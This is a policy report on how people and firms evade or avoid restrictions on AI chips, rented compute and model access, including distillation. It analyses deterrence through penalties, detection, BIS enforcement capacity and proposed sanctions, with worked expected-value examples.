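# Deterring and Detecting Evasion of Restrictions on AI Compute and Models

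## Which AI restrictions can be evaded, and when evasion pays

Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies restrict who may obtain the most capable AI systems and the means of building them, above all specialised chips. Developers install these chips, which come chiefly from the American firm Nvidia, by the thousand in data centres to supply computing power, or compute. They need a great deal of compute to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), and more to serve it to customers. The United States limits sales of such chips to China and some other countries for national security reasons. Some AI companies refuse to serve customers from certain countries, and some researchers want a worldwide limit on the size of training runs because they fear that a large enough run will produce a system beyond human control.

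People and firms get around restrictions on AI compute and models, sometimes lawfully and sometimes not. Whether they try depends largely on the gains and consequences they expect.

### Five kinds of restriction

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need one. Its current policy for China, set out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS considers sales of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, and presumes that it will refuse sales of anything stronger. Under the policy, an independent American laboratory must test samples before export, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships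 to American users, and the buyer must screen the people who will use the chips remotely. BIS brings civil cases against violators and the Justice Department brings criminal ones, which require knowing or wilful misconduct, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) explains. Individuals risk prison, fines and the loss of export licences.

A company can also rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre. Limits on renting compute are newer. The current example is a BIS rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries.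 The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts to 758 Nvidia H100 chips, or 758 H100-equivalents (H100e). Sellers must now obtain the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who its customers really are. If the data centre does not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

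The rule on remote access is also law, but its legal basis is less settled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law, and BIS issued the rule anyway. A defendant with good lawyers might therefore contest parts of the rule.

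AI providers' rules on who may use their models are contractual. Anthropic's terms of service, for example, permit use of its Claude models only in line with its policy on supported countries. The latest version of that policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, excludes organisations that are registered or headquartered in an unsupported country, or predominantly controlled by people or firms from one, wherever their staff work, as Vedomosti reported in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026). Anthropic enforces the policy itself, mainly by closing customers' accounts, which doesn't require a prosecutor. Chinese firms that obtained Claude despite the ban reportedly used methods that broke Anthropic's terms but neither American nor Chinese law, according to a July 2026 article in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal.

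Governments can, however, legally require a developer to revoke access. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of users.

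A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the computing power that a developer may use for one training run or hold in one place. Training runs are measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Worldwide caps have been proposed, but none is enforced. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed version and mentions 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling often used in regulatory proposals. It divides the work into setting the rule, enforcing it and verifying compliance, and compares these to a tax code, tax withholding and audits, respectively. Any cap would also have to be lowered over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

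Licences and reporting duties allow developers to train a model but attach conditions. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, uses a threshold of the same size, 10^25 FLOP, for a milder purpose. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold carries "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and the Commission can impose fines. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can also update the threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. A developer can evade these duties without smuggling anything, by understating a number or not reporting an incident.

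### Evasion and avoidance

Evasion means breaking a restriction and hiding the breach, while avoidance means getting the same result in a way the rules allow. Penalties and inspections work only against evasion, so a government that wants to stop avoidance has to change the rules.

In one of the cases that Morrison Foerster summarises, American prosecutors allege that the defendants ordered advanced chips through a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, and that their paperwork named end users in Malaysia and Thailand while the chips went to China. Naming false end users makes this evasion, because it hides the fact on which the licence depends.

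Renting was the main avoidance route. From 2023 a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it could apparently rent them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that a firm providing computational capacity was not exporting anything. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put remote access at up to a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia).

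The November rule closes much of this route, and BIS claims that part of it was already prohibited. An October 2023 control covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads those words to include chips for a data centre whose compute goes mostly to such a company, and says the control "is not, and has never been" limited to sales in which the Chinese company itself receives the chips. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advises firms that read the words more narrowly to disclose their violations voluntarily. If BIS is right, some of what looked like avoidance was a breach. It still wasn't evasion in the sense used here, because a firm that rented openly, relying on BIS's own guidance, hid nothing. Some renting remains lawful. The National Law Review article points out that chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so the rule by its terms does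 not cover compute that a Chinese company rents inside the United States.

Provider rules have moved the same way. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reported that companies from restricted countries kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Using a foreign subsidiary is avoidance if the rule is about location but a breach if the rule is about ownership, and a subsidiary that conceals its parent from an ownership rule is committing evasion. Ownership rules leave less room for avoidance, but they are harder to enforce because a chain of shareholders is harder to check than an address.

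### The vocabulary of deterrence

Criminologists describe a threat of punishment by its certainty, severity and celerity. Certainty is the probability that the authorities detect a breach and punish it. Many writers use the word for detection alone, which causes confusion because many detected breaches go unpunished. Severity is the size of the penalty a court, agency or company imposes. Celerity is how soon the penalty follows the breach. In the case of ALX Solutions, a California company, the alleged illegal chip exports began in October 2022, and even the first formal step, the Justice Department's announcement of charges, came almost three years later, in August 2025.

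Sanction awareness is what a would-be evader knows or believes about the rule, the risk and the penalty. Unlike the other properties, it is a fact about the evader's mind, so a government cannot change it directly by statute. If it doubles a prison term, a chip broker in another country may never hear of the change.

Specific deterrence discourages the person who was punished from offending again. General deterrence discourages other people, such as brokers who read of a smuggler's conviction and decide against smuggling. Entorf (2012), in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence*, notes that general deterrence requires a group of potential offenders whom a credible threat would stop. It makes no difference to people who would never break the rule or to those who would break it whatever the threat. Sanctions can also be useful without deterring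 anyone. For example, losing its export licences prevents a firm from exporting even if it is no more afraid of punishment than before.

### When evasion pays

The standard model of the choice comes from an essay of 1968 by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. Becker's premise is that offenders respond to costs and benefits much as other people do. In its simplest form the model needs three quantities. Let G be the gain from evasion, L the loss if the evader is punished, and p the chance of punishment. Suppose also that punishment wipes out the gain, as when customs officers seize the chips. The evader then keeps G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, and evasion pays if

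(1 − p)G > pL.

Rearranging gives G > p(G + L), so evasion pays as long as p is below the break-even chance of punishment, G/(G + L).

In some versions of this calculation, the offender keeps the gain even when caught. Entorf gives the example of a driver who can pay 3 euros for a parking space or risk a 20-euro fine. If wardens catch one in ten drivers who don't pay, the expected fine is 2 euros, which is less than the price of the space, so the driver doesn't pay. The driver would break even if the chance of being caught were G/L, here 15%. This version fits a developer that has already copied what it wanted from a model it was barred from using, because it keeps what it copied after its account is closed. It doesn't fit a smuggler whose cargo is seized, because the smuggler loses the gain.

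As a hypothetical example, suppose an evader gains 50 if they escape the penalty and loses 300 if they don't, in any unit of money. The break-even chance of being penalized is 50/350, or about 14%. If the chance is lower than that, the evader does better on average by breaking the rule, even though the penalty is six times the gain.

The chance of punishment is itself a product of several chances. Someone must notice the breach. Investigators must attribute it to a particular person or firm, who must be within legal reach, meaning in a country whose courts will act or with assets there. Then a prosecutor, agency or court must actually impose a penalty. Suppose that the authorities notice a quarter of breaches, attribute 80% of those, have half of the culprits within reach and punish half of the ones they can reach. Then

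p = 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Each probability in this chain looks reasonably high on its own, but their product is 5%. That is far below the 14% at which evasion would break even, so evasion brings an expected profit of 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 300 = 32.5.

Entorf similarly divides certainty for ordinary crime into detection, indictment and conviction. In Entorf's German example, the share of suspects whom courts formally convicted fell from 64% in 1981 to 42% in 2008, mainly because prosecutors dropped more cases. Even if the police had caught people at the same rate throughout, certainty would have fallen by about a third. For AI restrictions, the weakest stage will often be legal reach, since the buyer and much of the evidence may be in a country unwilling to help.

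If the government doubles the penalty to 600, the break-even value of p falls to 50/650, or 7.7%, so evasion still pays at 5%. If p stays at 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 950, more than three times its original size, to make compliance the better choice. Doubling the share of breaches that the authorities notice, from a quarter to a half, raises p to 10%, which is not enough at the original penalty either. Making both changes is enough, because 10% is above the new break-even of 7.7%.

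| Illustrative case | Chance of punishment | Loss if punished | Break-even chance | Expected result for the evader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 5% | 300 | 14.3% | +32.5 |
| Double the penalty | 5% | 600 | 7.7% | +17.5 |
| Double the noticing | 10% | 300 | 14.3% | +15 |
| Double both | 10% | 600 | 7.7% | −15 |

In this model, certainty and severity of punishment are close substitutes. Becker concluded that a state can spend less on catching offenders and keep the expected punishment unchanged by imposing heavier penalties on those it catches. He added that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher sentence. The calculations above assume an evader who cares only about the average outcome. Someone who enjoys risk will take some gambles with a negative expected payoff, and a cautious compliance department will refuse many with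 a positive one. Most surveys of ordinary crime find that certainty matters more than severity, so the two may not be close substitutes for real offenders.

The loss also has to matter to the particular evader. A fine of 300 means little to a shell company with assets of 10, whereas an established server maker might fear losing its export licences more than any fine.

Whether evasion pays also depends on whether a company can avoid the restriction lawfully. In the starting case, evasion is worth 32.5. If the same company can lawfully rent compute abroad and clear 40, it will rent, and smuggling will look rare even though enforcement hasn't improved. The National Law Review article makes this point about Southeast Asia, where companies can apparently serve Chinese customers lawfully without diverting chips into China. If the lawful route is closed, the company is choosing between 32.5 and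 nothing. On this reasoning, the November 2026 rule should make evasion more tempting, and more so the better it works against renting.

### When the evader guesses wrongly

Nobody considering evasion knows p or L. They act on guesses of both, so the formula describes their behavior only if it uses those guesses.

In the same illustrative case, the true chance of punishment is 5% and the true loss is 300. A would-be evader who believes the chance is 20% expects to lose 20 and stays honest, so weak enforcement deters them because they overestimate the risk. If the true chance is 20% but the evader believes it is 5%, they expect to gain 32.5 and go ahead, when they should expect to lose 20. The authorities will punish one such evader in five but deter none of them. Mistakes about the penalty have the same effect. Someone who believes the loss would be only 100 has a break-even chance of 33%,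 so a 20% risk will not stop them even if they estimate that risk correctly. Doubling the penalty does not change the behavior of evaders who don't hear about it.

It is hard to predict from theory whether people will give too much or too little weight to a small risk of being caught. In prospect theory, their account of choice under risk, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky held that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. The 5% risk of punishment in the example could therefore deter almost nobody, or more people than it would if they weighed it accurately. Entorf reports an argument from prospect theory that offenders give too much weight to a small chance of gain and so too little to the risk of being caught. That argument fits offenses that are unlikely to succeed, but in the example escape is 95% likely.

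Each undetected breach gives an evader reason to think detection is unlikely, so experienced evaders tend to lower their estimate of the risk. Entorf also describes offenders who assume after a conviction that they won't be caught again, which would undo some of the punishment's intended deterrent effect on them.

Delaying a penalty weakens deterrence, much as underestimating the penalty does. Suppose an evader discounts the future by 30% a year, a steep rate chosen for illustration, and expects a loss of 300 three years after the breach. The evader values that loss at about 137 today, so the break-even chance rises from 14% to 27%. Delay can therefore cancel much of the deterrence that a heavier penalty adds.

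### Four views of how to make restrictions hold

Advocates of heavier penalties want them large enough that even a small chance of punishment outweighs the gain from evasion. Advocates of detection would instead spend money on making evaders more likely to be caught, because they think a penalty that is rarely imposed deters few people. Advocates of blocking by design want chips and services that don't work for the forbidden use, so that dangerous development becomes "logistically and technically infeasible" as well as illegal, as Al Ramiah and colleagues put it for large training runs. Sceptics expect evasion to outpace enforcement wherever the gain is large enough, and want governments to restrict fewer things.

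## The case for heavier penalties

Advocates of heavier penalties begin with the evader's likely profit, and their favourite example is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models, but American companies object when rivals do it through false accounts and against the terms of service. In *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, published by Just Security in March 2026, Joe Khawam, a former State Department sanctions lawyer, wrote that a Chinese laboratory that distils an American model has a "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". The American developer closes the false accounts, but new ones replace them within hours, and no court or agency penalises the laboratory.

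Such a laboratory keeps its copy, and if its only loss is a closed account, the gain G exceeds the loss L and the break-even chance of punishment, G/L, is above 100%. Distillation is then worthwhile even for a laboratory that is certain the developer will notice afterwards. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a March 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly concludes that detection is unlikely to change the laboratories' incentives unless credible enforcement follows.

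Export officials say much the same about goods. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that many businesses used to treat export controls as "a cost of doing business" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). In February, the bureau's enforcement chief told Congress that its fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). The House China committee wants penalties "severe enough to deter Beijing's theft of American innovation", according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

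Khawam also argued that technical defences cannot change the incentive, but that now looks too strong. The Chinese developer Z.AI missed its planned November release of a flagship model partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The safeguards also slowed its rival Moonshot. Still, Anthropic reported in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, compared with 16 million in its February disclosure, so blocking accounts had apparently not discouraged many people from trying.

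The size of the gain is also disputed. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but thinks Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to their own engineering. On that view, ending the fraud would slow their progress but not stop it.

### The penalties now available

The main American statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As Congress enacted it, a person who wilfully violates it risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. According to Peters, the maximum civil penalty is the higher of about $374,000 and twice the value of the unlawful transaction.

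Peters contrasted the $374,000 flat amount with the roughly $1.2 million per transaction that the law on arms exports allows. The difference matters less than it seems for AI hardware, because the maximum penalty is already twice the value of any deal worth more than $187,000. In one alleged smuggling scheme, servers cost an average of about $227,000 each. Raising the flat amount to $1.2 million would affect only deals worth less than $600,000. To raise the maximum for larger deals, Congress would have to raise the multiple.

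Whether a fine of twice the sale's value is heavy depends on the seller's profit margin. Suppose a seller has a 30% margin on a forbidden sale and keeps the profit even when caught. With that fine, the seller breaks even if the chance of punishment is 15%. If the chance is 5%, the fine would have to be six times the sale's value to remove the expected profit.

Forfeiture directly reduces the profit from evasion, because a court takes the goods or the proceeds. BIS's enforcement work led to $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures in the 2025 fiscal year. BIS can also deny a person export privileges, which bars them from taking part in exports subject to its rules and bars others from supplying them with the goods those rules cover.

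The government can act against foreign firms without proving a violation. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to organisations on BIS's Entity List, and BIS will probably refuse it. To list an organisation, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is acting against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The President can go further under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 by declaring a national emergency and blocking a firm's property. Americans must then stop all dealings with the firm.

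| Penalty | Firm with American business | Firm without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | Usually pays, so that it can go on trading | Can ignore the fine unless it has assets within reach |
| Prison | Managers risk arrest at home | Staff risk arrest mainly when they travel |
| Forfeiture | Loses goods and proceeds | Loses only what passes through a cooperating country |
| Denial of export privileges | May have to close if it lives by exporting | Loses lawful access to American goods |
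| Entity List | Loses American suppliers | Loses little if it already smuggles or rents its chips |
| Blocking sanctions | Loses customers, bank accounts and cloud services | Loses dollar payments and partners who fear sanctions themselves |

### What companies have paid

The largest recent penalty fell on Applied Materials, a Silicon Valley maker of chipmaking equipment. In February 2026 the company settled with BIS for $252 million over $126 million of illegal shipments to China through a South Korean subsidiary (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The penalty was twice the value of the shipments, the statutory maximum. The customer was SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2020.

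Applied Materials feared that waiting for a licence could put $1 billion a year of business at risk, according to Kharon, a risk intelligence company. So it began building its machines in the United States, finished them in South Korea and wrongly concluded that this made them foreign goods outside the American rules. By Kharon's account, the company misread the law rather than hid a breach, so the case is poor evidence about evaders. The fine equals about three months of the revenue that Applied Materials feared losing, and it came more than five years after BIS first told the company that it needed a licence.

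Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million, plus fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department. Cadence admitted in its plea agreement that employees had transferred sensitive design technology to a Chinese university. American officials believe the university uses such technology to build supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions.

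BIS fined some companies far less. Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian supplier that also sold to SMIC, settled for a little over $1.5 million. It had no formal compliance procedures, and one of its executives told BIS that the company hadn't known the sales were illegal. If so, the threat of a fine couldn't have deterred Coastal, but a similar firm that heard about such a fine might hire a compliance officer. Peters asked for heavier fines partly to give companies an incentive to invest in compliance.

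Kessler testified that attitudes in business had changed dramatically, and cited BIS's total penalties, which rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Those totals show that BIS can collect large sums from companies that want to keep trading in the United States. Kessler gave no figures for violations before and after the increase, so it is hard to tell how much illegal trade the fines prevented.

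### A plan for escalating sanctions

Khawam's Just Security article proposes three phases of pressure on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the Chinese developers that Anthropic named in February 2026. The pressure is meant to stop their distillation campaigns, so each phase comes with conditions for reversing it. The developers could earn relief by making verifiable commitments to end the campaigns and dismantle the networks of false accounts behind them.

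In Phase 1, BIS would put all three on the Entity List and refuse licences by default, with an exception for talks on AI safety. This would override the January 2026 policy that allows some chip sales to China case by case. Khawam admits that listing would not stop the laboratories from renting chips abroad, and that listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. A BIS rule would extend a listing to any company at least half owned by a listed firm, but BIS has paused that rule until 9 November 2026, as Mondaq notes.

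In Phase 2, the President would declare a national emergency over the misappropriation of American AI and forbid American cloud companies from selling the three laboratories computing power for training. Unlike BIS's November rule on renting abroad, this ban would cover chips inside the United States. The President would also block the property of executives and engineers who took part in the campaigns and people who ran the false accounts. Adding the laboratories to two further lists would limit their access to American investors and Pentagon contracts and label them as tied to China's military.

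Phase 3 applies to laboratories that continue regardless. The President would block all their property and that of companies they own, then threaten to do the same to foreign cloud providers and chip smugglers that serve them. Those firms would have to choose between serving the laboratories and using the American financial system.

Khawam concedes that China may retaliate. American AI companies sell little there, so Beijing could hit back harder by restricting exports of critical minerals. The United States has hardly any capacity to separate heavy rare earths and little buffer against a long cutoff. Khawam proposes escalating gradually, tying every step to documented conduct and preparing for shortages. Going straight to Phase 3 would invite retaliation and use up the threat at once.

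### No listing for distillation so far

As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have listed or sanctioned any AI developer for distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened such sanctions in July, and in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to impose them.

The government has acted against Chinese AI companies for other reasons. In January 2025 BIS listed Zhipu, now Z.AI, for helping to modernise China's military. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities on 19 October 2026 over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI technology, and that the next day the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, which it considers a supply chain risk. On 23 November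 BIS listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, along with Megaspeed and several other firms (The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*), citing a risk that they would divert chips. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips, and in late October it persuaded a federal judge to block some restrictions that followed from one of the military lists in Khawam's Phase 2, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

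DeepSeek came closest to receiving the penalty that Khawam recommends. An interagency committee approved it for the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held back its listing and those of more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing (The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026)). The government can be less likely to impose a heavier penalty because it has more to fear from China's response. Within a week of the October sanctions, China's commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it punish foreign firms for infringing Chinese trade secrets.

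Khawam defends this kind of discretion in *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (Just Security, May 2026). A President who may impose sanctions, but doesn't have to, can postpone them or trade them for better conduct. This works well for bargaining with three named laboratories but less well for general deterrence, because a fourth laboratory can reasonably hope that diplomats will bargain its penalty away too.

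### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced this bill, H.R. 8283, in April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended it and approved it 43–0, but the full House has not passed it, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill-tracking page. Khawam noted in May that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill.

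As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* would give the government 180 days to identify foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" and foreign firms that knowingly supply accounts to customers whom a provider bars because of their location. The State Department would publish the attackers' names. Officials would then vote on whether to add an organisation to the Entity List if it attacked or supplied accounts after the first assessment. Organisations that stopped in time would avoid the vote, but the President could still block the property of any organisation the government had identified, including for earlier attacks.

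Critics object mainly to the definition of an extraction attack, which covers customers who merely break terms of service that forbid using a model's outputs to train another model. Companies write those terms themselves and change them often. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reported proposals to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list. These changes would make the penalty harder to impose but easier to defend, and would spare researchers who broke a contract without deceiving anyone.

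The AI Cyber Defense Act, a newer bipartisan bill, contains no penalties. It would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance against distillation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Representative Pat Harrigan, one of its sponsors, nevertheless describes the incentive much as Khawam does, saying that rivals can copy American models for 5 to 10% of what the originals cost.

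### When the evader is out of reach

Many of the people who could face these penalties live in China, where Just Security concedes that the United States would struggle to enforce an indictment. A front company elsewhere may have no money to pay a fine. Advocates reply that evaders depend on other firms to build, sell or house servers, or to supply accounts, and that many of those firms have American staff, customers or suppliers to lose.

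An alleged smuggling scheme that Gerut describes supports this reply. Prosecutors say that in October 2023 three men tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million by passing off Thai companies as the customers. Even if the men thought that nobody would punish them, another company with more to lose had compliance controls that stopped the purchase. It is unclear whether that company was careful because of the possible penalties. Prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion diversion scheme. He has pleaded not guilty.

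The government is extending this pressure to firms abroad. Under the November rule, some foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies must get BIS's permission by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Pressure on intermediaries creates problems for honest firms. Just Security expects Entity List designations to burden American cloud providers with screening, and expects blocking sanctions to raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on freely published Chinese models. Screening is also getting harder. Exporters could once make Chinese distributors name their final customers, but Beijing has told Chinese businesses to ignore certain American sanctions, and a practitioner interviewed by Kharon expects fewer of them to cooperate. Evaders can also move to suppliers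 that do no business with America. Only the weaker penalties in the table's last column apply to those suppliers.

The officials who ask for heavier fines also want more investigators. Kessler told Congress that BIS's enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and requested an increase from 299 posts to 669. Peters has also asked Congress for a longer limitation period for BIS to bring cases.

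## The case for making detection more likely

A company that smuggles $120 million worth of banned chips already risks a civil penalty of up to $240 million. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, argue that the chance of being caught is too low. Their paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points to China's long history of smuggling American technology, which has rarely led to civil or criminal penalties. BIS had $55 million for export enforcement of every kind in 2024, and smugglers probably made more than twice that from three reported deals. Anyone can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to expose it.

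The hypothetical evader described earlier gains 50 by escaping, loses 300 if punished and faces a 5% chance of punishment, assuming that the authorities notice only a quarter of breaches. If they noticed every breach and did everything else as before, that chance would rise to 20%. This is above the break-even point of about 14%, so smuggling would no longer be worthwhile, even without a change in the law. But better detection alone could not raise the chance of punishment above 20%. A smuggler who stood to lose only 150 would break even at 25% and carry on even if every breach were noticed, so deterrence through detection still depends on heavy penalties and on the authorities being able to reach the culprits.

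### Inspections and the people who do them

An end-use check is an inspection to confirm that exported goods are where, and with whom, the exporter said they would be. BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The figure covers all controlled exports, not just chips. BIS's roughly 25 export control officers, who work at American embassies and consulates, did about 88% of the checks, an average of roughly 65 each.

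Few BIS officers work where chip smugglers operate. In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist counted six officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and had to carry out inspections, investigate violations and deal with local businesses. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

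An inspector also learns only where the chips are on the day of the visit. Grunewald and Fist describe a case, first reported by the news site The Information, in which a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s through a Malaysian shell company. A broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them, and some weeks later the chips went to China. Prosecutors allege a staged inspection in the Supermicro case too.

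BIS has been getting more money, though less than it requested. For fiscal 2026, BIS (2025) requested $303 million and 830 positions. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that Congress gave it $235 million, up from $191 million the year before. For fiscal 2027, BIS requested $450 million and 1,077 positions. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that this request includes 290 more special agents, who investigate violations, and would raise the number of export control officers abroad to more than 65. As of late November, Congress had not approved the extra agents.

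A larger budget for BIS doesn't necessarily lead to more checks on chips. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but BIS spent much of the recent increase on controls against Russia and on a new office for protecting communications supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needed.

The Commerce Department has also used BIS special agents to guard Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, citing credible threats against him. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, and three or four at a time were guarding him, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees, including experts in export enforcement, left the department within 18 months.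 On 20 November the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

Lutnick told Congress in April that new agents would bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That may be true, but BIS can collect large fines and still catch few smugglers. It imposed about $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, of which $252 million came from a settlement with one large Californian company, Applied Materials.

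### What sellers know about their buyers

BIS relies largely on exporters to screen buyers and report suspicious orders. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95% of the market for AI chips, so a few companies could in principle monitor nearly the whole trade. But Nvidia mostly sells to companies that build servers, which often sell through several layers of distributors and resellers. Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens after a distributor has sold the chips, when neither Nvidia nor the server maker is monitoring them.

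Some chip companies do more than the law requires. They check customers' addresses, audit distributors' sales records, forbid resale by contract and let employees report smuggling anonymously. Grunewald and Fist expect such measures to help but not to reduce smuggling dramatically. These measures also depend on sales staff, who earn money from the orders they are supposed to question. One smuggler told The Information that "strong personal relationships" with sales representatives at server makers had helped him get thousands of chips.

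The law can discourage a seller from asking questions. Criminal penalties require wilful misconduct. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the seller knew of the violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. A company that doesn't know where its chips end up therefore runs little risk of being penalized. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS treat a failure to investigate clear warning signs as a knowing violation.

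Grunewald and Fist also proposed that sellers notify BIS whenever a controlled chip leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries or changes owner. BIS adopted part of this idea in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. They must report those exempt sales each month, naming the parties, the product, the quantity and the final destination, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An official could compare the exporters' reports with the data centres' disclosures and ask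 about any chips that appear in only one.

### Identity checks on rented compute

A company that rents out compute can see who pays the bill and how many chips the customer uses, which a chip seller usually can't. American officials have tried several ways to use this information. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. A year later it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, but never enforced it. The November 2026 rule on remote access formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and introduced the current KYC duties.

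Exporters must now keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, and these must cover indirect Chinese ownership or control of its customers. Exporters must also warn the data centre that it will need BIS's permission if it later starts supplying Chinese companies with compute above the threshold. The permission requirement stays with the hardware, so it applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, as WilmerHale notes. Sellers no longer gain much by not asking, because a data centre's silence now counts against them.

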